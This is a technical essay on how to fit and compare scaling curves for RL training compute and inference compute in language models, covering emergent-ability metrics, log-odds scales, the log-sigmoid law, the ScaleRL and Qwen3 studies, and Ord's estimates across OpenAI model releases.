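Mixing questions of different difficulty can distort the shape of a curve as well as its steepness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that pooling easy and hard questions can produce an apparent sudden threshold even though scores on each group rise more smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes tasks of differing difficulty that follow overlapping U-shaped and inverted-U curves as models grow, so overall performance appears to stagnate.

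### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were already arguing over how much the choice of metric matters before reasoning models appeared. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed 137 "emergent abilities", tasks on which models scored close to random until, past a certain size, performance rose sharply. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

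Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the answer is right only if every step is. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 1% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Accuracy per step improves gradually, but the score looks flat at first and then rises sharply. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found mostly smooth curves when they replotted such results with continuous measures, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

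Other papers looked for jumps that remain under a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability a model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of all the probabilities. All three began to improve only when the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* likewise reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a small model's output.

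*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) argued that an abrupt change in a metric doesn't show that a new capability has appeared, and that the only way to tell is to examine what changed inside the network. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all, and leaves open which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

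The 2023 argument about whether progress is sudden also applies to comparing how steep progress is with RL and with inference, because the shape of a curve on a percent axis depends on the scoring rule as well as on the model. The remedy is harder to apply to the AIME, because a grader marks each integer answer right or wrong and developers rarely publish anything finer than the average. A researcher can plot that average on another scale, but this doesn't recover how close the model came on the problems it missed.

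### Choosing and reporting a scale

If every score lies between about 20% and 80%, percent correct is good enough and is the easiest scale to explain, but extending the line beyond that range can mislead. When scores in a comparison go above 80% or below 20%, log-odds is the better default, because it accounts for the limits at both 0% and 100%, and the evidence for an S-shape is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula. The log error rate suits comparisons that stay near the top of a test, where each remaining mistake matters. It is a poor choice at low scores, despite the good fits that Tan and colleagues obtained there, because it cannot represent a slow start.

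A researcher should choose the scale before calculating the slopes, because choosing afterwards makes it too easy to pick the one that gives the more interesting answer. Plotting the scores on each scale and looking for a consistent bend is a useful check on the choice, but it requires scores from well outside the middle of the range and many more questions than one AIME provides.

A common way to adjust a perfect score is to add half a question to the right answers and half to the wrong ones, which gives 30 out of 30 a log-odds of 4.1. Adding a tenth of a question instead gives 5.7, so a slope that ends at a perfect score depends heavily on the arbitrary amount added. Fitting the logistic curve directly to the counts of right and wrong answers avoids the problem. It also gives less weight to scores near the limits, which carry less information about the slope.

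Having results for each question improves a slope estimate more than any choice of scale. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that exponent from the success rates of individual problems. Their relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line through the averages.

A report of a slope should at least give the raw scores at both ends, the number of questions and runs, the increase in compute, and the slope on percent correct, log-odds and log error. It should also state the base of the logarithm. An exponent of 0.114, as in the RL fit for the largest Qwen2.5 model, is the same slope as 0.26 natural-log units per OOM, and a reader who mixed the two up would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. For the two invented gains over 100x compute, the report would look like this:

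| Gain over 100x compute | Points per OOM | Log-odds per OOM | Natural log of error rate per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 0.69 | −0.34 |
| 80% to 95% | 7.5 | 0.78 | −0.69 |

Percentage points and log error rate lead to opposite conclusions about which kind of compute scales better, so any such claim would depend on the choice of scale.

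## Fitting an S-shaped curve whose plateau is not 100%

Log-odds and the log error rate both stretch the scale near 100%, as though any model would solve the whole test given enough compute. Many RL runs level off well below 100%, so their slopes on either scale shrink as they near the plateau. Readers may mistake this for a sign that RL scales badly. Estimating the plateau along with the steepness avoids this mistake if the data extend far enough along the curve.

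### The log-sigmoid law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a curve that several later papers build on:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

- R(C) is the score after an amount C of RL compute.
- R₀ is the score before RL begins.
- A is the plateau, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
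- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around Cmid.

Let g = (R − R₀)/(A − R₀), the share of the possible gain that the model has made. The law then becomes g/(1 − g) = (C/Cmid)^B, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by 10^B. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain multiplies the odds by 81, which takes log₁₀(81)/B ≈ 1.9/B orders of magnitude more compute. That is 81 times the compute if B is 1, and about 13 times if B is 1.7.

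The slope in points follows in the same way as for the logistic curve. With x = log₁₀ C,

dR/dx = ln(10)·B·(A − R₀)·g(1 − g).

In the special case where a model starts at 0% (R₀ = 0) and would eventually reach 100% (A = 1), g is the score, and the law becomes a straight line in log-odds with a slope of B·ln(10) per OOM.

### How the researchers fitted it

Khatri and colleagues ran RL on an 8-billion-parameter model, using mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured compute in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and the longest run took 100,000.

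They held 1,000 problems out of the training set. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each one 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve. With 1,000 problems, the standard error from the choice of problems is at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with 9 for one run on a 30-question AIME.

Fitting A, B and Cmid all at once proved difficult, so the researchers tried every plateau A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 values of Cmid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. For each pair they found the best B, then kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They left out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because scores rise quickly in that phase and don't yet follow the curve.

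Three runs of the same recipe gave plateaus within 0.015 of each other, so the researchers treat a difference in A of less than 0.02 as noise. They give no such margin for B, because B depends on A. In the longest run, fitting from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70, while fitting the entire run gave A = 0.655 and B = 1.56, so B was about 8% lower when A was 0.01 higher.

### The sigmoid against a power law

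Research on pre-training usually fits a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B with a constant D. Khatri and colleagues compared the two curves on the longest run, whose score levelled off near 0.65:

| GPU-hours used in the fit | Plateau from the power law | Plateau from the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The power law gave the right plateau only when the researchers fitted it to high compute alone, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. It fails elsewhere because, like the power law for the error rate, it can't represent a slow start. The fitted midpoint of this run is about 10,900 GPU-hours, and both windows in the table start well before it. A power law fits the rising half of the S as part of a long, gradual approach to a much higher plateau. By 30,000 GPU-hours the fitted curve has made about 85% of its gain and the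 problem disappears, because far above Cmid the log-sigmoid law turns into a power law with D = (A − R₀)·Cmid^B.

The comparison slightly favours the sigmoid because the search stopped at 0.800 and so could not return a plateau of 1.0. But the fitted plateau of 0.645 is well inside the search range, so the limit didn't produce the result.

The forecasts are a weaker test than they first appear. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and found that it closely matched the score up to 100,000. But by their own parameters, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and made only another 5% by the end. If the total gain was 40 points, the forecast covered a rise of about 2. Likewise, the fit for their larger model, Llama-4 Scout, ended at 16,000 GPU-hours, when the model had made about 90% of its gain. These runs show that the law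 describes the approach to a plateau well, but they are much weaker evidence that someone could have found the plateau before the curve began to bend.

### Why log-odds don't straighten the curve

Suppose a model starts RL at 25% and levels off at 65%, with B = 1.7. These are invented values close to those of the longest run. The slope then depends on the scale and on how much of the gain the model has already made:

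| Share of gain made | Score | Compute relative to Cmid | Points per OOM | Log-odds per OOM | ln((R − R₀)/(A − R)) per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 0.27x | 14.1 | 0.68 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 45% | 1x | 39.1 | 1.58 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 61% | 3.6x | 14.1 | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 64.6% | 15x | 1.6 | 0.07 | 3.9 |

Between half of the gain and nine-tenths of it, the slope falls by a factor of 2.8 in percentage points and 2.7 in log-odds. Log-odds barely correct the flattening because a score of 61% is too far from 100%. With the log error rate, the slope still falls by a factor of about 2.0, which is only slightly better.

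B is the same in every row. A researcher who knows R₀ and A can find B by plotting ln((R − R₀)/(A − R)), the log-odds of the share of the gain, against the base-10 logarithm of compute. The plot is a straight line with slope B·ln(10).

Near the plateau, this scale is sensitive to small errors, much as log-odds are near 100%. If the score is 63% and R₀ is 25%, the rescaled value is 3.2 for a plateau of 64.5% and 2.7 for a plateau of 65.5%. A one-point error in the plateau A, which is smaller than the 0.02 margin, shifts the last points on the line as much as a real change in compute of about a third.

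### Does ScaleRL beat GRPO through A or through B?

Khatri and colleagues assembled the ScaleRL training recipe from existing techniques and compared it with several established recipes, including one modelled on DeepSeek's that uses the algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. ScaleRL outperformed the other recipes and reached a fitted plateau of 0.61. Its advantage could come from a higher plateau A, a larger exponent B, or both. A slope in points doesn't show which, because it is proportional to B·(A − R₀).

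The researchers' experiments with single changes to a GRPO-like baseline suggest both. Three of the changes mattered most:

- *Numerical precision.* The chips that write answers and the chips that update the model calculate slightly different probabilities. Higher-precision arithmetic in the model's final layer reduced the mismatch and raised the plateau from 0.52 to 0.61.
- *Loss function.* Replacing the clipped loss of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with one called CISPO raised the plateau by a large margin.
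- *Scheduling.* With PipelineRL, the chips that write answers receive each new version of the model as soon as it is ready. The plateau stayed similar, but B rose substantially, largely because the chips spent less time idle.

If the model starts at 25%, the precision change alone raises the possible gain from 27 to 36 points. With B unchanged, that makes the curve a third steeper at its midpoint.

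The researchers also ran the experiment in the opposite direction, starting from the full ScaleRL recipe, undoing one change at a time, and training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the plateaus stayed within 0.02 of each other, and the versions differed mainly in efficiency. Restoring the DAPO loss, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The changes probably overlap, so the rest of the recipe makes up for the loss of any one. ScaleRL's advantage over GRPO therefore comes from A and B together, and no fixed share of it can be assigned to each part.

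The GRPO run also stopped following an S-curve after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when it became unstable as more and more of its answers ran into the length limit. The log-sigmoid law can only rise or level off, so any A and B for this recipe describe the part of the run before that point.

Cmid can also make one slope steeper than another. Two ScaleRL runs differed mainly in how long the model's answers could be:

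| | Up to about 14,000 tokens | Up to about 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| B | 1.92 | 1.89 |
| Cmid, GPU-hours | 2,542 | 11,272 |
| Score at 10,000 GPU-hours | 59% | 43% |
| Slope at 10,000 GPU-hours, points per OOM | 10 | 42 |

(The last two rows follow from the law if both runs start at 25%.)

The two runs have almost identical exponents (B), but at 10,000 GPU-hours the long-answer run's slope is four times as steep because that run is still in the middle of its curve, while the short-answer run is close to its plateau. The long-answer run is 16 points behind at that stage and overtakes only at around 37,000 GPU-hours. Comparing slopes at 10,000 hours would therefore favor the run that eventually scores higher, while comparing scores would favor the other, but neither comparison would measure a difference in B.

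### Straight lines from the early part of a run

Most researchers can't afford to train until the curve bends, so they often fit the log-linear law instead, which is a straight line of score against the logarithm of compute.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles with checkable solutions. Most of their RL runs covered only the early part of the curve, too little to estimate the plateau, so they replaced the sigmoid with its first-order expansion, R = Rref + b·(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ Cref), where Cref is a reference amount of compute and Rref is the fitted score there. Only the runs of their 20-million-parameter model had enough data to determine a full sigmoid.

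The slope b in this formula is the local value of ln(10)·B·(A − R₀)·g(1 − g), so it combines the exponent, the size of the possible gain and the model's position on the curve. Slopes generally rose with the amount of pre-training data, but on easy puzzles the stronger models were close to saturation and their slopes came out too low. Taken at face value, those slopes would mean that stronger models gain less from RL. Shen and colleagues used puzzles of intermediate difficulty for their main fits to avoid this.

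An invented example shows why the early part can't reveal the plateau. Both curves below start at 25% with B = 1.7, but one has a plateau of 65% and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other a plateau of 100% and a midpoint of 14,500:

| GPU-hours | Score, plateau 65% | Score, plateau 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27.4% | 27.5% |
| 5,000 | 34.4% | 35.5% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| 30,000 | 59.6% | 83.1% |
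| 100,000 | 64.2% | 97.3% |

The curves differ by about one point up to 5,000 GPU-hours and by 33 points at 100,000 GPU-hours. Well below the midpoint, the law is approximately R₀ + (A − R₀)·(C/Cmid)^B, so a higher plateau A with a later midpoint Cmid gives nearly the same scores in that range.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how well each law predicts scores beyond the fitted range. They used GRPO to train two versions of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point total compute was nearly twice that of the first 200 steps.

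Within the fitted range, the two laws often fit almost equally well. For the mathematics-only run on AIME 2024, R² was 0.981 for the log-sigmoid and 0.982 for the straight line. Beyond step 200, the better predictor depended on the training problems. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, so the log-sigmoid better predicted its later scores on AIME, the MATH500 set of competition problems and a planning test, while the straight line's predictions were too high. Under either law, forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

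The fitted plateaus also show how little a short run can reveal:

| Test and training problems | Fitted A | Midpoint, training steps | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, mathematics only | 1.000 | 207 | 87.4% |
| MATH500, mathematics and code | 0.909 | 48 | 88.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding), mathematics only | 1.000 | about 20,000 | 35.3% |
| AIME 2024, mathematics only | 0.379 | 77 | 33.1% |

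On MATH500 the two runs scored within a point of each other at step 200, but their fitted plateaus are 9 points apart. Both plateaus of 1.000 are the highest value the search allowed, so the data did not put an upper limit on the plateau in these cases. The midpoint at step 20,000 is also uninformative because the fit ended at step 200, and Cheng and colleagues call it weakly identified. Even the plausible-looking plateau of 38% on AIME 2024 is doubtful, since this run later followed the straight line more closely.

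Theory doesn't settle which law to use. Cheng and colleagues treat RL as gradually shifting a model's choice towards strategies that work, and prove that both laws approximate this process over a limited range. The log-sigmoid has the smaller error bound in most of the cases they plotted. But in one case, where the probability of choosing a working strategy rises from 65% to 95%, the bounds are about 4.9 points for the log-sigmoid and 1.75 for the straight line.

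Meta reported such a straight line for Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. According to Cheng and colleagues, the model's training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. That is consistent with a constant return to RL, but also with the middle of an S-curve whose plateau lies beyond the last measurement. Training scores are weaker evidence than scores on held-out problems, because they can also rise when a model has learned its training problems.

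Counting steps instead of compute also changes the slope. As training went on, the Qwen3 models wrote longer answers, and each step took more GPU-hours. On AIME 2024, the mathematics-only run gained about 18 points per tenfold increase in steps but only 13 per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. Its fitted B was 1.61 in steps and 1.23 in GPU-hours. Comparing RL in steps with inference in tokens would overstate RL's slope relative to inference.

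### Other S-shaped curves

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) compared the log-sigmoid with several other S-shaped curves. Five already trained models worked on 134 long tasks in software, science, mathematics and other fields, for at least 12 hours per attempt, and received feedback along the way. The horizontal axis is the time a model spends on the task, which is closer to inference compute than to RL training.

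| Curve, with score against time | Typical error, points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit (cumulative normal curve) | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Log-linear | 0.717 |

All four S-curves fit clearly better than the straight line, though they have three adjustable parameters and the line has two. The S-curves differ from one another by at most 0.014 points, which is far too small for any ordinary test to detect. The data were unusually smooth because the researchers averaged over many tasks and counted each model's best score so far, which can never fall. Single tasks showed long flat stretches and sudden jumps, and the fit improved steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks. A curve from 30 AIME questions will be much rougher.

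Curves that fit equally well can imply different plateaus when the data stop early. On a logarithmic axis, a log-sigmoid that starts from zero is steepest at 50% of its plateau, a Gompertz curve at 37% and a Weibull curve at 63%. If a model's score rises fastest at 30%, the log-sigmoid implies a plateau of 60%, the Gompertz curve 82% and the Weibull curve 47%. Data that extend past the bend remove most of this disagreement. In *EdgeBench*, log-sigmoid curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours of data predicted the average score for the rest of the 12 hours to within one point for all five models.

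### A learning plateau or a ceiling of the test

The fitted A may be a measurement ceiling, which would limit any model, or a learning plateau, which is the most that one model can reach with one training recipe. Telling them apart takes evidence beyond a single curve.

The simplest check on whether a fitted plateau is the test's ceiling is whether another model or recipe scores higher on the same test. ScaleRL's plateau of 0.61 wasn't the ceiling, since longer answers raised it to 0.645 and the larger Llama-4 Scout reached 0.71. In an even clearer case, the mathematics-only RL run on Qwen3 scored 33% on AIME 2024, with a fitted plateau below 40%, while the same base model scored 63% after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions written by a larger model.

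Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per question from the mathematics-only run, and the model solved 25 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions at least once. At most five questions were out of its reach, so most of its errors were on questions it could solve occasionally. An RL plateau between 30% and 40% on this test would be due far more to unreliability than to impossible questions.

Answer-length limits fall between the two categories, because they restrict both what a model can learn and what it can show. Raising the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens lifted ScaleRL's plateau by 3.5 points, so the lower limit had caused part of the flattening. A plateau can also appear on one test but not another. In ScaleRL runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated early while scores on the held-out problems kept improving. Fitting an S-curve to the benchmarks alone would have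 made it look as if learning had stopped.

### Why RL slows as training accuracy nears 100%

RL on problems with checkable answers can cause a real learning plateau that is easy to confuse with a benchmark ceiling, because both appear near 100%. The model learns from the difference between its right and wrong attempts. When it gets every attempt at a problem right, each reward equals the average reward, so the update from that problem is zero. With 16 attempts per problem, this happens 19% of the time if the model's success rate is 90%, and 61% of the time if it is 97%. The reward therefore provides less information as accuracy on the training problems approaches 100%.

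Cheng and colleagues analyse a model of RL that gives the size of the effect in a simple case with one training problem. If π is the probability of choosing a strategy that works, and the penalty for moving away from the original model is very small, π grows at a rate proportional to [π(1 − π)]² per unit of compute. Dividing by π(1 − π) gives the growth rate of the log-odds, which is proportional to π(1 − π). This is the same factor that flattens the slope in points on a logistic curve. Switching to log-odds removes the compression caused by a bounded score, but it doesn't remove this slowdown, which is in the learning itself.

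Unlike a measurement ceiling, which depends on the test, the slowdown depends on the training problems, so a developer can delay it by supplying harder ones. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed each training problem once the model's pass rate on it reached 90%, and the fitted plateau rose. A model may also run out of useful reward when its average pass rate is far below 100%. If it always solves 61% of its training problems and never solves the rest, no problem produces a mixture of right and wrong attempts, and learning stops at 61%.

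### A fitting procedure

A researcher with several scores along a single RL run, or along a range of inference settings, can fit the curve as follows.

1. Keep the test, the answer-length limit and the number of attempts per question the same for every point. Measure compute in FLOP or GPU-hours for RL, and in tokens for inference.
2. Measure R₀ directly, before any RL, and decide in advance how much of the early training to leave out.
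3. Try a grid of values for A and Cmid, find the best B for each pair and keep the combination with the smallest squared error. Let A go all the way up to the known ceiling of the test, so that the search can't force a low plateau.
4. Fit a straight line to the same points. If it fits about as well, report its slope with the range of scores it covers, and don't quote a plateau.
5. Refit using only the first half of the compute range and compare the forecast with the second half. Check how much of the fitted gain the model had made by the halfway point, because a forecast that starts at 90% of the gain is easy.
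6. Repeat the whole run if possible, to find out how much A varies by chance.
7. To compare two curves whose plateaus agree within that variation, refit both with the average A and compare the values of B, as Khatri and colleagues did for ScaleRL. If the plateaus differ by more, report A, B and Cmid separately.

Several results mean that the fit has failed, even when R² is high:

- A is at the edge of the search range, as in the Qwen3 fits with a plateau of 1.000.
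- Cmid lies beyond the last measurement.
- A changes by more than the variation between repeated runs when the fit starts or ends at a different point.
- Some scores are above the fitted A, where ln((R − R₀)/(A − R)) doesn't exist, or so close below it that noise decides the slope.
- The points bend consistently away from a straight line on that scale.
- Scores fall as compute rises, or the share of answers that hit the length limit climbs. In the ScaleRL study, runs with the standard batch size typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off.

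## Comparing two kinds of compute at the same score

Fitting a plateau takes a long run and hundreds of test questions, and developers rarely publish that much about their leading models. A researcher who only wants to compare RL with inference can skip the fit. They can choose two scores on one test, such as 33% and 66%, and find how many OOMs of each kind of compute it takes to get from one to the other. These OOMs are measured on the horizontal axis, so stretching or squeezing the vertical axis doesn't change the result.

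### Why the scale cancels

Let R(C) be the score after an amount C of RL compute, with inference held fixed. Let S(I) be the score with an amount I of inference compute, with the trained model held fixed. Both scores rise with compute. Choose two scores p₁ < p₂ that both curves pass through, and read off the four amounts of compute for which

R(C₁) = S(I₁) = p₁ and R(C₂) = S(I₂) = p₂.

RL needs log₁₀(C₂/C₁) OOMs to get from p₁ to p₂, and inference needs log₁₀(I₂/I₁).

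Now replace every score p with h(p), where h is any increasing function, such as log-odds. An increasing function never gives two different scores the same value, so the RL curve reaches h(p₁) at C₁ and at no other amount of compute. The same goes for the other three readings, so neither number of OOMs changes. The slopes do change, to

(h(p₂) − h(p₁)) / log₁₀(C₂/C₁) for RL and (h(p₂) − h(p₁)) / log₁₀(I₂/I₁) for inference,

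but dividing one by the other cancels the numerator. The ratio of the slopes is the ratio of the OOMs on every increasing scale.

Some flaws in a test cancel for the same reason. If a tenth of the questions have wrong answer keys, every score shrinks to nine-tenths of its true value. If a model can guess the right answer to a quarter of the questions, every score moves up towards 100% by a fixed rule. In both cases, the measured score is an increasing function of the true score.

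The same method can compare two models at a single score. Suppose a model with more RL matches an older one while using fewer tokens. Let F be the score as a function of x = log₁₀ C and y = log₁₀ I, and let Fₓ and F_y be its slopes in the two directions. Small changes that leave the score where it is satisfy Fₓ·dx + F_y·dy = 0, so

−dy/dx = Fₓ / F_y.

The left side is the OOMs of tokens saved per OOM of RL compute, and the right side is the RL slope divided by the inference slope. Changing the score's scale multiplies both slopes by h′(F), which again cancels. Ord's slopes are 15 points per OOM for RL and 30 for inference, so the ratio is one half, and ten times the RL compute should reduce the tokens needed for the same score by half an OOM, a factor of about 3.2.

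This proof covers only the score axis. Changing the units of compute can still alter the result, as it did for the Qwen3 runs. If a model's answers get longer in proportion to the number of RL steps, total RL compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100x the compute gives only 10x the steps. A model that needs 100x the RL compute to match each 10x increase in inference compute would then need only 10x the RL steps.

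### An invented case with a known answer

Suppose every OOM of inference compute adds 1.4 to a model's log-odds and every OOM of RL compute adds 0.7, so the inference slope is twice as steep. A researcher has inference data from 20% to 50% accuracy and RL data from 80% to 95%.

Going from 20% to 50% raises the log-odds by 1.39 and takes 0.99 OOMs of inference, a slope of 30 points per OOM. Going from 80% to 95% raises the log-odds by 1.56 and takes 2.23 OOMs of RL, a slope of 6.7 points per OOM. The researcher concludes that the inference slope is 4.5 times as steep. By that ratio, matching 100x more inference would take nine OOMs of RL, or a billion times the compute, when the true figure is 10,000x.

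| Scores covered | Inference, points per OOM | RL, points per OOM | Inference slope ÷ RL slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference 20% to 50%, RL 80% to 95% | 30.3 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Both 20% to 50% | 30.3 | 15.2 | 2.0 |
| Both 80% to 95% | 13.5 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Inference 80% to 95%, RL 20% to 50% | 13.5 | 15.2 | 0.9 |

If the score ranges are swapped, RL looks slightly better than inference. Measuring both slopes over the same score range gives the right ratio at either end of the test, even though the slopes are less than half as steep at the top as lower down.

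Log-odds would also have given the right ratio here, because the invented curves are straight lines on that scale. They stop being straight if the test has faulty questions. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, for example, the researcher sees 18% to 45% for inference and 72% to 85.5% for RL. Inference then looks 3.6 times as steep as RL in log-odds, while comparing the two at equal scores still gives a ratio of 2.

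### How noise in a score becomes noise in compute

Reading a chart sideways doesn't remove the luck in a score. It converts an error in points into an error in compute, and the conversion gets worse where the curve is flat. If log-odds rise by β per OOM, a score of p on n questions has a horizontal standard error of 1/(β√(np(1 − p))) OOMs. For one run on a 30-question AIME, with the invented slopes, this gives:

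| Score | Inference | RL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.26 OOMs (1.8x) | 0.52 OOMs (3.3x) |
| 80% | 0.33 OOMs (2.1x) | 0.65 OOMs (4.5x) |
| 95% | 0.60 OOMs (4x) | 1.20 OOMs (16x) |

At a score of 95%, the researcher can't estimate the RL compute to within a factor of 16 in either direction. The equal-score method therefore needs scores well away from the benchmark's limits as much as an ordinary slope does.

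### From o1 to o3 to GPT-5

Besides the two o1 panels, Ord compares successive OpenAI models at different token counts. He reasons that o3 used about ten times the RL compute of o1, so his rule predicts that o3 should need about a third of the tokens to match o1. On OpenAI's AIME chart, he measured a shift of about 3x between the two models' trend lines. He found about the same shift between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench, in which models fix real software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

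This comparison has an advantage over the training graph from the o3 launch, where longer answers may have caused part of the rise. Both models here have scores at several answer lengths, so a reader can compare them at the same length or the same score.

Cutting inference compute threefold with ten times the RL compute means that one OOM of inference is worth 1/log₁₀(3), or about 2.1, OOMs of RL. This estimate is sensitive to how one reads the gap. A 2.5x gap would give 2.5 OOMs, and a 4x gap would give 1.7.

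The AIME chart gives only a rough estimate of the gap. With one run per setting and the invented slope of 1.4, the difference between two curves at 80% has a standard error of about 0.46 OOMs, almost as large as the 0.48 OOMs in a threefold shift. The true error is probably smaller, as with the o1 panels. SWE-bench gives a much more precise estimate because OpenAI uses 477 tasks, so a score near 75% has a standard error of 2 points, which on the same slope is a factor of about 1.2 in tokens.

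The comparison also depends on whether the horizontal axis measures tokens or cost. Ord describes the o1 and o3 chart in terms of tokens, but OpenAI's launch post groups its charts of the two models under the heading "Cost vs performance", and cost also depends on the price per token. If o3's tokens had cost a third less than o1's, a threefold gap in cost would be only a twofold gap in tokens, and an OOM of inference would be equivalent to 3.3 OOMs of RL.

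OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) provides a second estimate of the token shift for GPT-5. It reports better performance than o3 with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens, a 2x to 5x reduction that includes Ord's estimate of 3x. Because GPT-5 also scored higher, the reduction at an equal score would be larger.

The weak point is the RL compute. OpenAI gives no figure for GPT-5, and Ord says only that the shift "would fit the expected pattern" of a further tenfold increase. The tenfold step is therefore an assumption, and the ratio depends on it heavily:

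| Assumed RL increase from o3 to GPT-5 | OOMs of RL per OOM of inference, if tokens fall 2x | If tokens fall 3x | If tokens fall 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10x | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 30x | 4.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 100x | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

Ord's rule is one entry in this table. If RL and inference were equally effective, a threefold increase in RL could explain the same chart. The GPT-5 comparison fits the rule but can't confirm it, whereas for the o3 comparison OpenAI at least stated the size of the increase.

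### What else changed between releases

The charts do show that the newer model cost less at scores both models reached, and this holds on every scale. But RL compute may not have caused the saving, because a new release differs from its predecessor in other ways. For example, OpenAI also used RL to train o3 to use tools such as web search and Python, and it may have changed the base model or the training method.

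Developers can also train models to write less. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic substantially reduced the length of Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. A change like that moves the curve to the left whether or not the developer spent more on RL.

Epoch AI gives an example of how large these shifts can be. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. If RL compute alone had produced this 8.6-fold saving, OpenAI would have used about 74 times as much of it under Ord's rule. But o4-mini is a smaller model from another family, so the two differ in far more than RL. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

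If other improvements produced part of the threefold shift from o1 to o3, RL compute is worth less than Ord's rule implies. If half of the shift, on a logarithmic scale, came from elsewhere, ten times the RL compute would save only 1.7x in tokens, and an OOM of inference would be worth 4.2 OOMs of RL.

The exchange rate also depends on the training recipe. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's on comparable tests, though those tests used far less compute than o1 or o3. It expects that OpenAI and others have made RL considerably more efficient since then, partly through better and more varied training problems, so a ratio measured on o1 may not apply to models from 2026.

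Similar caution applies to Ord's calculation linking three kinds of compute. He starts from the estimate that 1,000x more inference gives the same capability as 100x more training, which he takes from Andy Jones (2021), who studied board games, and from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023). Since he finds that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, he concludes that a 1,000,000x increase in RL compute would match a 100x increase in pre-training. The arithmetic is valid if all the comparisons cover the same scores on the same test, but these come from different tests and different kinds of model. The 1,000,000x figure is therefore a rough guess, which Ord calls an educated one.

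### Where the method breaks down

Comparing the two kinds of compute at the same score requires a range of scores that both curves cover. In the invented case, the researcher has inference data from 20% to 50% and RL data from 80% to 95%, so the curves share no scores. Extending either curve would require assuming a shape for it, and the choice of scale would matter again. It is better to collect more data by testing the RL checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) with shorter answers, which lowers their scores and may bring them into the range of the inference data.

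Sparse data cause a subtler problem. Many models offer only a few reasoning-effort settings, so a chart may have three points per model, and the score to be matched usually falls between two of them. Suppose a model scores 50% with one unit of inference compute and 95% with 100 units. Those two points don't determine how much compute it needs to score 80%.

| Interpolating along a straight line in | Compute needed for 80% |
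|---|---|
| Percent correct | 22x |
| Log-odds | 8.7x |
| Log error rate | 6.2x |

The data only narrow the answer to between 1x and 100x. The proof requires the exact compute from each curve, but interpolation gives only an estimate. If both target scores are measured points on one curve, only the other curve needs interpolating. An extra measurement close to the target score reduces the error more.

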